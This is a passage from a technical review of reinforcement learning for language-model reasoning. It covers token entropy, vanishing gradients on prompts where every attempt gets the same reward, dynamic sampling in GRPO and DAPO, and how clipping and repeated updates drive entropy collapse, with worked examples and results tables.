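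$$h(a \mid s, r) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\Pr(r \mid s, a)}{\Pr(r \mid s)}$$

The agent described earlier searches the web half the time, and succeeds in 90% of rollouts when it searches and 10% when it answers from memory. It therefore searched in 90% of its successful rollouts and 10% of its failed ones. Ideal training would shift the policy towards the distribution of successful rollouts and away from the distribution of failed ones.

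The average size of the shift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals the mutual information between the token and the reward, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the token:

$$I(a; r \mid s) \le H(a \mid s)$$

For this agent, the mutual information is 0.37 and the limit is 0.69. For the agent that always searches but picks one of eight phrasings, the mutual information is zero and the limit is 2.08. Entropy therefore measures how much credit a token can receive, which may be more than it should receive. Whether that credit is positive or negative depends on whether the rollout succeeded. He and colleagues call the combination of capacity and sign "signed capacity".

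Like the dispersion bound, the limit is useful for ruling tokens out, but it ranks the remaining ones poorly. Information about a reward that is always 0 or 1 also cannot exceed 0.69, however uncertain the token is. The cutoff for the top 20% of tokens in Wang and colleagues' data was 0.672, so nearly all of their forking tokens have the same effective limit. The limit is also an average over outcomes, so like the dispersion bound it gives almost no weight to a rare action, even if only that action succeeds.

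To test the idea, He and colleagues split the tokens in each group of rollouts by whether the rollout succeeded and whether the token's entropy was above average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of the four sets separately and tested it on AIME 2024. Among tokens from successful rollouts, training on the low-entropy set took about 5.5 times as many steps as training on the high-entropy set to reach the same average accuracy, and gave a 12% lower pass@32. Among tokens from failed rollouts, the model learned about 1.5 times as fast from the high-entropy set and ended with higher average accuracy.

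These results fit the prediction that confident tokens offer small gains that soon run out. They do not isolate capacity as the cause, because high-entropy tokens also produce larger gradients, so some of the difference in speed may come from larger steps.

### Whether entropy finds the decisions that matter

Large gradients or large capacity do not make a token important, and earlier results already gave reason to doubt that high entropy does. An independent reader labelled only about a fifth of the cuts chosen by entropy in mathematical solutions as decision points, and forcing variety at the most uncertain early position trained a model less well than forcing it at the first token. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews work on shortening models' reasoning and finds no agreement on whether high-entropy tokens mark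 real forks in the reasoning or only uncertainty.

The main evidence in favour is a temperature experiment by Wang and colleagues. They sampled tokens with entropy above 0.672 at one temperature and all other tokens at another, then varied each temperature in turn while Qwen3-8B solved AIME problems. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more at high-entropy tokens than at the others. Raising it was far less harmful at high-entropy tokens than at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense.

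Both effects have simpler explanations. Lowering the temperature at a token that is already 99.9% certain changes almost nothing, so it can't do much harm. Raising it can do harm because unlikely tokens are then sampled more often. With only two candidates, a temperature of 2 raises the chance of the unlikely one from 0.1% to about 3%, which would put some thirty wrong tokens into a response of 1,000 such positions. The experiment shows that a model tolerates randomness at uncertain positions and needs some of it there, but not which of those positions decide the outcome.

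Uncertain tokens also tend to cluster, so a list of the most uncertain positions may contain the same decision many times. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) found this in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* when they compared ways of choosing where to branch from existing solutions. They gave each method the same sampling budget and counted the problems for which it produced at least one correct solution.

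| Where the new solutions branch off | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 10.0% |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 12.0% |
| Evenly spaced positions | 13.3% |
| Starts of the sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3% |

Branches from high-entropy tokens differed most in meaning right after the split, but they repeatedly covered the same narrow stretch of the solution. The gap between token entropy and even spacing, which ignores the text, was only 1.3 points, so token entropy had no clear advantage. Entropy gave a better result for whole sentences, which suggests that it contains useful information that an analyst can recover by grouping neighbouring tokens before choosing where to sample.

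Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, report what looks like a more direct contradiction. They studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a larger teacher's token probabilities on text the student generates. They chose 200 types of token on which the two models still disagreed after training and blocked the student from generating each one in turn. If accuracy fell significantly, by at least a percentage point, they called the token a pillar, meaning the model could not reason properly without it. They found seven pillars on MATH500, including "certain" and "strategic", and three different ones on an instruction-following benchmark. Across all 200 types, the correlation between entropy and the change in accuracy had an absolute value below 0.07.

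This is weaker evidence against entropy than it seems. With 200 tests at the 5% level, about ten false alarms per benchmark would be normal, and no individual pillar remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Jiang and colleagues point out that all ten effects were harmful, which would be unlikely if they were independent false alarms. But each comparison used the same baseline accuracy, so a baseline that was high by chance could make all of them look harmful. If most of the measured effects are noise, their correlation with anything will be close to zero, and with 200 points a correlation of 0.07 is within one standard error of zero. The test also forbids a word everywhere, although a decision belongs to one position, and a model can often use a synonym.

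Entropy fails most clearly as a guide to which tokens to train on when the questions involve images. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry and science problems with pictures. Training on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens gave an average score of 56.5% over seven benchmarks, below the 57.1% from training on all tokens and barely better than random selection. To find out why, they added noise to each image and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Of the fifth of tokens that depended most on the image, 41% were not among the most uncertain fifth. A clear picture often leaves little doubt about the next token, so a model can be confident when it reads information from the picture.

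All rollouts in a group share the same image, so a token can depend heavily on the image without varying much between rollouts. A nearly certain token still has an advantage close to zero, however much it depends on the image. The best selection rule, which averaged 58.8%, multiplied a token's dependence on the image by its entropy, so it favoured tokens that were high in both. Removing entropy from the rule lowered the average by about 0.9 points, and removing either of its two measures of image dependence lowered it by about 2.7.

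## When every attempt earns the same reward

Token entropy helps predict where in a response training will change a policy. On some prompts, every attempt earns the same score, so the reward doesn't change the policy. The prediction that training stalls on such prompts has stronger support than the other two predictions, and that support includes a proof from 2023. When rewards are 0 or 1, however, making this prediction requires only an estimate of the success rate.

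### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small. For rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x)\rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}(R\mid x)^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the average reward on prompt $x$, $L$ is the response length, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly changes in the model's parameters can move its logits. The limit doesn't depend on the average reward, so the gradient can vanish even on a prompt where the policy does badly.

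The cause is the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. For a single choice, the gradient for the logit of option $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \ell_v} = \pi(v)\,\bigl(r(v)-V\bigr)$$

The policy gradient on an option's logit is the probability that the policy takes the option, multiplied by the difference between the option's reward and the average reward. If the reward barely varies, every option is either rare or has a reward close to the average, so every gradient is small. Suppose one option always succeeds, the others always fail, and the policy takes the good one once in 1,000 attempts. The good option's logit gets a gradient of about 0.001. Imitation training on that option would give a gradient of 0.999, because imitation raises the option's probability however rarely the policy takes it.

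The proof divides whole responses into those whose reward is within $c$ of the average and the rest. The first group contributes at most $2L\gamma c$ to the gradient. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often responses in the second group occur, so that group contributes at most $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}^2/c^2$. Setting $c = \mathrm{SD}^{2/3}$ gives the theorem.

The recursion for policy variance implies a tighter limit of $\gamma\sqrt{L}\,\mathrm{SD}$ when the environment is deterministic. At each step, the sizes of the logit gradients add up to the average absolute advantage, which cannot exceed the square root of the policy variance. The policy variances across all steps add up to the reward variance.

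Razin and colleagues tested the theorem on GPT-2 and T5-base, both very small by current standards. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variation and a low average reward. On one of them, NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when imitation training came first. Raising the learning rate, the temperature or the entropy bonus did not help. After a short round of imitation training on 1% of the labelled prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full imitation training.

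Poor exploration could also have explained these results. To rule this out, the paper uses classification tasks with so few possible answers that the gradient can be computed exactly. Reinforcement learning still made very slow progress on inputs whose reward barely varied at the start of training, while imitation training learned them quickly.

### Later tests

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from the gradient to training time. It proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}(R)^{-1/3}$, so a thousandfold drop in initial variance makes the lower bound on that time ten times larger.

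They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, which are networks that score responses in place of human judges. The initial reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the first epoch's gain in the reward used for training, and at 0.83 with the gain in a separate reward treated as the ground truth. One reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly but left only small gaps between their scores, and training with it was slower than with less accurate reward models. Over longer training, however, inaccurate reward models can make the true reward level off early or fall, so variance predicts the speed of training better than its final result.

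These experiments used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it, as GRPO does, would cancel any uniform shrinking of the gaps within a prompt, so the effect may be weaker with GRPO.

*RAGEN-2* sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients in each group, for agents that act over several turns. The gradient from the reward rose steadily with variance. The gradient from the regularisation terms, which keep the policy close to its starting point and its entropy high, was about the same in all six groups. These terms therefore dominate the update on low-variance prompts, where training can change the policy without teaching it the task.

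### Identical rewards in GRPO

For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact size of GRPO's first update on a group. If $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the update is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average scores, in the gradient sense, of the successful and failed attempts. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success, and zero when all the attempts succeed or all fail.

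The chance of a uniform group, in which every attempt earns the same reward, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. The table gives this chance for groups of eight.

| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Attempts needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 43% | under 0.1% | 14 |
| 0.02 | 85% | under 0.1% | 54 |
| 0.005 | 96% | under 0.1% | 204 |
| 0.95 | under 0.1% | 66% | 24 |

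Dividing by the standard deviation helps only a little on the hardest prompts. At a success rate of 0.005, it roughly triples the average update for a given difference between $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$, but the update still shrinks in proportion to the success rate. This agrees with Li's limit on how often a policy that rarely succeeds can find a much better action.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform, as would 17% of groups of 64. They conclude that 11.2% of the problems would give no signal at any group size, because all 64 attempts had the same result. That estimate is too pessimistic, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row 53% of the time.

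### Dynamic sampling and its cost

DAPO, the variant of GRPO mentioned earlier, skips uniform groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones, a rule called dynamic sampling. In the original paper, *DAPO* (2025), adding this rule raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%. The rule was the last of five changes, each tested on top of the previous ones, so its effect alone could be different.

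The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 250 mathematics problems. Dynamic sampling generated about 138 responses per step and reached 60.5% accuracy on MATH500, while ordinary GRPO generated 64 and reached 54.5%. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) resampled the same prompt, up to a cap, whenever all the responses in a group earned the same reward. This took 1.48 times as many groups and raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 37.7% to 38.5%. Generation time need not grow in proportion to the number of responses, because the longest responses often determine how long a batch takes.

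Dynamic sampling also shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, the program discards most groups from hard prompts, and proposes sampling more attempts on those prompts. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that larger groups cut the rate of uniform groups by 17% in a very large model. After this and other changes, about 5% of groups were still uniform.

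*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about step 75. The paper suggests this happened because filtering can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only worse ones. But *DAPO*'s rule discards whole groups of responses, so either the experiment used a different rule or the explanation is wrong.

### Learning from uniform groups

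Other methods try to extract a signal from uniform groups. RL-ZVP gives larger advantages to tokens with higher entropy. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that entropy doesn't indicate whether a token helped or harmed the reasoning, and instead uses a contrastive signal meant to track whether each token is correct. When training used only uniform groups, this method did 3.2% better than RL-ZVP on average.

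*EmoGavel* (2026) adds the correct answer to groups in which every attempt fails. Much like imitation training, this uses a response the policy did not produce. Adding the answer is easy when the task is a choice between two labels, but a long proof would need a worked solution.

*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) raises the sampling temperature on prompts that no longer give a training signal, and reports higher average accuracy in mathematics. Raising the temperature did not help in the 2023 experiments, where the models often continued the input text instead of doing the task. A higher temperature probably helps only when useful alternatives are already fairly likely.

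### Choosing prompts by estimated success rate

Avoiding unhelpful prompts before generating any attempts takes less compute. Sha and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model try each of the 250 problems 16 times, and used its success rates as a first guess for the 7-billion-parameter model's. Their method ranks prompts by the expected chance of a mixed group, accounting for uncertainty about the success rate. A prompt with a known success rate of 50% gives a mixed group of eight attempts 99% of the time. If the success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the chance falls to 78%.

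During the first ten training steps, 13.8% of groups were uniform, compared with 37.9% when prompts were chosen at random. Over sixteen runs, adding the first guess to the method more than halved early uniform groups but hardly changed final accuracy (a gain of 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.5). Combined with dynamic sampling, the method generated 10.6% fewer responses than dynamic sampling alone and was equally accurate. This saved about 875 responses per run, but the first guess required 4,000 responses from the smaller model, so it is worthwhile only if developers reuse it.

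A success rate measured before training can also go out of date. Ellison and colleagues compare a prompt whose success rate rises from 5% to 20% with one that rises from 55% to 92%. The second gains more accuracy, but about half its groups of eight become uniform, while most of the first prompt's groups become mixed.

To find prompts of the first kind, the method briefly trains a copy of the model on 512 prompts, then tests every prompt four times on both the original and the copy. Each prompt's score is its chance of producing a mixed group at the copy's success rate, multiplied by how much its chance of producing an all-fail group fell after the short training run. Favouring high-scoring prompts raised the share of mixed groups from 45.8% to 60.7% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The method matched ordinary training's best accuracy with about 85% as many rollouts, including those used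 for the short training run and the tests.

They also tested whether the score provides information beyond the initial success rate. They took the third of mathematics prompts with the lowest initial rates, then trained one policy on the high-scoring half and another on the low-scoring half. The first reached 40.1% accuracy and the second 32.8%.

This is a real forecast, but four attempts per prompt are too few to match the halves properly. A prompt with a true success rate of 15% fails all four attempts 52% of the time, so it can look the same as an impossible one. The tests on the copy then add four more attempts, which may only identify prompts that were easier from the start. Repeating the tests on the untrained model would show how much the short training run adds.

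### When the variance comes from another source

Even large reward variance doesn't help if the policy doesn't control its source. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. A second model, which training did not change, answered the questions. During training, the reward rose steadily on an instruction-following benchmark but stayed flat on AIME 2024, even though the answers there varied between right and wrong.

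Before training, they had the policy write 16 system prompts and sampled 128 answers per question with each. They then split the variance of each system prompt's measured reward into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{r})\right] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{M} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Here $p$ is the success rate with a given system prompt, the bar denotes the average over the $N$ system prompts, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance over them, and $M$ is the number of answers sampled with each. The first part is noise from the answering model. The second is the real difference between system prompts, which is the numerator of the system prompt's first-order Sobol index. The noise was larger than the real differences on AIME, but smaller on the instruction-following benchmark.

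Suppose the policy writes two system prompts equally often, with success rates of 40% and 60%. The difference between the prompts contributes a variance of 0.01 and the chance variation in a single answer contributes 0.24, so the system prompt's index is only 0.04. Averaging 32 answers per prompt raises it to 0.57.

Gao and colleagues then trained on each of ten AIME questions separately. The gain in reward rose roughly in line with the variance between system prompts. Training on all thirty questions together had failed because different questions favoured different system prompts, so the differences largely cancelled out.

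Of the studies here, this comes closest to using a sensitivity index to forecast a stall. It covers only ten questions, and Gao and colleagues report a correlation rather than a forecast. The index also treats the whole system prompt as one input, so it doesn't locate decisions within the text.

### Three causes of low variance

Rewards may barely vary because the policy has solved the task, because success is too rare, or because the reward doesn't depend on the parts of the behaviour that vary. When rewards are 0 or 1, an estimate of the success rate $p$ distinguishes the first cause from the other two. It also gives the variance, $p(1-p)$, so Sobol indices don't improve the basic prediction of whether training will stall. When rewards are graded, the average may not reveal a lack of variation, but measuring the variance directly is still enough to make that prediction.

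A success rate near zero is harder to interpret. Suppose the three-choice policy from earlier still solves 10% of its problems, but the scoring program accepts only answers inside a tag that the policy never writes. Every reward is then zero, so the Sobol indices are undefined. Scoring the same attempts without the tag requirement would restore the original variance, with a first-order index of 0.44 for approach. If instead the policy almost never found the sound approach, removing the requirement would change little. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a measure suited to this comparison, the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary under a given reward function.

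| Cause | Success rate | Same attempts under a more detailed score | Effect of forcing rare options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | Near 100% | May vary in ways that don't matter | Little gain possible |
| Success too rare | Near 0% | Few or no better attempts | One option, or a combination, raises the reward |
| Reward ignores what varies | Often near 0% | Clear differences in quality | No gain from options the reward ignores |

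The last two causes can overlap. If the analyst adds the tag to the list of choices, it becomes a rare option that would raise the reward, and Morris screening could find it. A developer could then relax the check or teach the policy to write the tag. A policy can also reach a near-zero success rate by getting worse, as happened in one run described in the next section.

Verma advises developers to track the share of uniform groups from the first step, and suggests rewards with a range of values as one remedy. Sensitivity analysis can help check such a reward before training. Suppose a developer gives the policy that never writes the tag a bonus of 0.1 for four of its eight wordings. Groups are now usually mixed, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the small bonus produces advantages as large as a full reward would. But wording now has a Sobol index of 1 and the other two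 choices have indices of 0, so training would reinforce only the wording. A developer who tracked only the share of uniform groups would see it fall and could conclude that the problem was solved.

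## Entropy collapse during training

As a policy loses entropy, its attempts at the same prompt become more alike, and more often they all earn the same reward. The starting model gives some information for forecasting which way entropy will move during training, but much less for forecasting how far it will move or whether the change will hurt accuracy.

### A formula linking entropy to accuracy

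Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. They used GRPO and three other algorithms, with no term in the objective to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy dropped steeply at first and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

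The same type of curve fitted all the runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is the average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. Suppose $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$. Accuracy is then 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. The last figure, $b - a$, is a ceiling, because accuracy rises only as entropy falls, and entropy cannot fall below zero.

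For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The curve's coefficients hardly differed between algorithms and changed smoothly with model size, so developers might be able to estimate a large model's accuracy ceiling by training smaller ones.

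This is less of a forecast than it seems, because the formula converts entropy into accuracy. Predicting accuracy at a later step therefore requires knowing the entropy at that step or assuming it will reach zero. If these runs followed the average pattern, most of the gain had already happened by the end of the first 36 steps, which made up 15% of the run. Two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will usually fit a smooth curve, whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues doubt that the relationship is universal, because other researchers found different entropy patterns with other models and with training data from other policies.

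### The covariance rule

Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. When an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z$, the entropy at a position changes by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(a\mid s),\,\Delta z_a\right)$$

Entropy therefore falls when the update mostly raises the logits of tokens that are already likely. The natural policy gradient, a version of the update that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, changes each logit by a step size $\eta$ times the advantage. This gives

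$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(a\mid s),\,A(s,a)\right)$$

Consider a state with two actions, which the policy takes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.325. If the likely action earns 1 more on average than the rare one, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, and the covariance is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times 1 = 0.198$$

Reinforcing the likely action therefore lowers entropy by about $0.2\eta$ per unit of advantage gap. If the rare action is better by the same amount, the covariance changes sign and entropy rises by about as much. The approximation is good for small steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, reinforcing the likely action lowers entropy by 0.0194, compared with a predicted 0.0198. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each logit change by the action's probability, which reduces the size of the effect to about $0.036\eta$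 but does not change its direction.

The policy variance is 0.09 in both cases, so an analyst cannot use it or a Sobol index to predict whether entropy will rise or fall. But the analyst can compute the covariance without extra rollouts, because the continuations sampled to estimate policy variance also provide the necessary advantages.

If a choice has no effect on the reward, as with the agent that picks one of eight equally likely phrasings, the covariance is zero. Entropy can still fall because individual updates are noisy. Eight equal probabilities have the highest possible entropy, so any random change to them lowers it. Training can therefore make the agent's wording less varied even though the reward favours no phrasing.

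In most training runs the covariance is positive, because a pretrained model's likely answers tend to be better than its unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues tracked the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one action. It stayed positive throughout and declined as the loss of entropy slowed. It was also larger on prompts that the model solved more often, so the mix of easy and hard prompts affects how fast entropy falls.

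### What the starting model can forecast

The rule uses only probabilities and advantages, so an analyst can estimate the covariance before the first update. A positive average covariance suggests that entropy will fall at first, and a negative one suggests that it will rise.

The average may be hard to estimate accurately. Cui and colleagues computed each token's contribution to the covariance at the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B. The mean was 0.003, but the top half of tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The mean is small because much larger positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. All the tokens in a rollout also share the same estimated advantage, so a million tokens contain far less information than a million independent measurements.

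Their calculation also simplifies the rule. The rule compares a token with the alternatives at the same position, but the calculation compares the token's log-probability with the batch average. A token chosen from two equally likely options can then look unusually unlikely, because the tokens chosen at most other positions have probabilities near 1. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared the resulting estimates with the measured entropy change at each token. For three models, the rank correlation was only 0.04 to 0.08. Their own formula, which uses the entropy at each position and accounts for clipping, reached 0.61 to 0.72.

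The original rule works much better with the full next-token distribution. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested it on 44 intervals between saved checkpoints. The rule gave the right direction of entropy change in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. But the calculation used the logit changes between the two checkpoints, which are unknown before training. The result confirms the link between logits and entropy, but doesn't test whether advantages measured on the starting model predict how the logits will change.

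Even a perfect estimate would describe only the start of training. Suppose the rare action in the two-action example is better by 1 and $\eta = 0.1$. Entropy rises for about 22 steps and peaks at 0.69, when the two actions are equally likely. It then falls, returning to its starting value around step 44 and continuing towards zero. The initial covariance correctly predicts the rise but not the later fall.

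### Gaining accuracy without losing entropy

A policy can become more accurate without losing entropy. In the experiment described at the start, Jin and colleagues held Qwen2.5-Math-7B at its initial entropy of 0.366 by adding an entropy bonus to the objective whenever entropy fell below that level. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO, whose entropy fell to 0.018.

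Cui and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs without such interventions, so this result does not contradict the fit. But it shows that the ceiling $b - a$ is a limit of that way of training, not of the model itself.

The formula also implies a strong negative correlation between entropy and accuracy on every benchmark. Jin and colleagues found one only in coding. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to +0.42. Entropy correlated positively with pass@64 on all five, between 0.13 and 0.59. It therefore seems to matter more for the range of problems a policy can solve in many attempts than for its accuracy in a single attempt.

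Two of their runs show that entropy can be only loosely connected with average accuracy. One used only tokens with zero or positive advantages and ended with an entropy of 0.015. The other used only tokens with zero or negative advantages and ended at 0.88, about 60 times as high. The two runs had average accuracies in mathematics of 42.3% and 42.7%, respectively.

Yu and colleagues compared six training algorithms on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the algorithms' ranking by entropy differed from their ranking by accuracy. They ran each combination only once, and several of the benchmarks are so small that a single problem matters, as on AIME, where one is worth 3.3 percentage points. The rankings could therefore be unstable even if entropy did affect accuracy.

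Their results for the GTPO algorithm are more convincing, because its entropy was close to zero after a quarter of training and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model and algorithm | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% |
| 3B, GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| 7B, GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% |

Losing nearly all its entropy reduced GTPO's single-attempt accuracy only slightly but lowered its pass@64 by several points. A forecast of whether collapse will be harmful therefore has to specify which measure matters.

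### Which entropy disappears

Part of the link between entropy and accuracy may come from the way researchers calculate the average. For a given prompt, average token entropy is

$$H = p\,H_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{failure}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate. Yu and colleagues compared successful and failed responses to the same questions. In all 12 of the trained models, failed responses had higher token entropy, and the difference was statistically significant in 10.

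Suppose successful responses have an average entropy of 0.2 and failed ones 0.4. If training raises the success rate from 20% to 70%, average entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.26 even if both kinds of response stay as varied as before. A drop like this reflects fewer failures and is no reason for concern.

Losing distinct ways to solve a problem is more serious. To measure this loss, Yu and colleagues sorted valid solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, $e^{H(Z)}$, where $Z$ is the strategy. This is behavioural entropy expressed as a count, so two equally common strategies count as 2. After training, the models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of their original effective number of strategies. Those that kept more also tended to have a higher pass@64, but this correlation is based on only five or six models of each size.

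A model that keeps 84% may still have lost nearly all its variety. If it initially used the equivalent of 1.2 strategies per problem, it would keep 83% even after collapsing onto a single one. We would need the starting number to know how much of its variety the model lost.

### How clipping changes entropy

Entropy can also fall for reasons unrelated to which choices earn a reward, such as clipping, which sets separate limits on raising and lowering a token's probability. With both limits at 20%, the upper limit can never affect a token whose probability is above 83%, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. The upper limit therefore restricts only less likely tokens, and reinforcing those tends to raise entropy.

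The lower limit has the opposite effect. A token with a probability of 1% loses a fifth of that probability when its logit falls by 0.22, while the logit of a token at 99% has to fall by 3.3 for the same proportional loss. The lower limit therefore mainly protects rare tokens from further suppression, which keeps entropy up.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves both effects for a simplified update at positions where one token dominates. Such positions are common. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. When training started from a model with random weights, which gives tokens nearly equal probabilities, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

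Training models on random rewards isolates the effect of clipping. These rewards are unrelated to the tokens, so without clipping they would not change entropy on average. With both clipping limits at 20%, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models because the upper limit had the stronger effect. Sensitivity analysis of the reward could not have predicted this fall, since the reward did not depend on the policy's choices.

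Park and colleagues also tested clipping with real rewards, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting. Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, but average accuracy hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower limit reduced both, to 50.2% and 35.6%. The standard deviations for pass@32 were 2.6 to 4.7 points, so of the two changes in pass@32, only the gain from removing the upper limit looks larger than the variation between runs.

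### Repeated updates and narrow training data

Clipping has no effect on the first update after a batch of rollouts, because the policy has not yet changed. Developers often split a batch into several parts and make one update with each. By the later updates, the policy differs from the one that produced the rollouts, and clipping starts to take effect.

Jin and colleagues varied both the limits and the number of updates. The table shows averages over the five mathematics benchmarks. All runs used the same starting model and training problems.

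| Training setting | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Two updates | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Four updates | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Four updates, upper limit raised to 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Four updates, lower limit widened to 28% | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Four updates, lower limit narrowed to 12% | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
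| Four updates, no clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

With one update per batch, entropy still fell from 0.366 to 0.118, so clipping is not the only cause of collapse. More updates per batch made it fall further. With the upper limit at 28%, entropy rose during training, and more updates made it rise faster. Repeated updates therefore amplify the change in entropy, whether the other settings make it rise or fall.

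Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% increased final entropy by a factor of 30. Both runs started from the same model, so measurements of that model could not have shown which run would collapse.

The choice of training problems also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on smaller subsets of the problems, chosen at random or by clustering similar problems. Smaller subsets led to lower entropy, and clustered subsets led to lower entropy than random ones of the same size in all but one case. The loss of entropy did not necessarily reduce accuracy, as a model trained on 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set of roughly 17,000.

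Developers know all these settings before training, so a forecast can take them into account. But besides analysing the starting model, they would need evidence from earlier training runs to estimate the settings' effects.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

A few tokens contribute most of the covariance, so Cui and colleagues proposed restricting the updates on those tokens alone. Clip-Cov randomly selects some of the tokens with very high covariance, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest covariance (0.2% of all tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one) and penalises changes to their probabilities.

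The table compares both with ordinary GRPO and with raising the upper clipping limit to 28%. Its figures are plain averages of the seven benchmark scores that Cui and colleagues report, and they differ from the published averages by up to 1.3 points.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| GRPO, upper limit 28% | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
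| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

KL-Cov also kept entropy at more than ten times the level where GRPO's plateaued. These gains are further evidence that the ceiling in the formula depends on the training method. However, Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the level at which they held entropy and accuracy.

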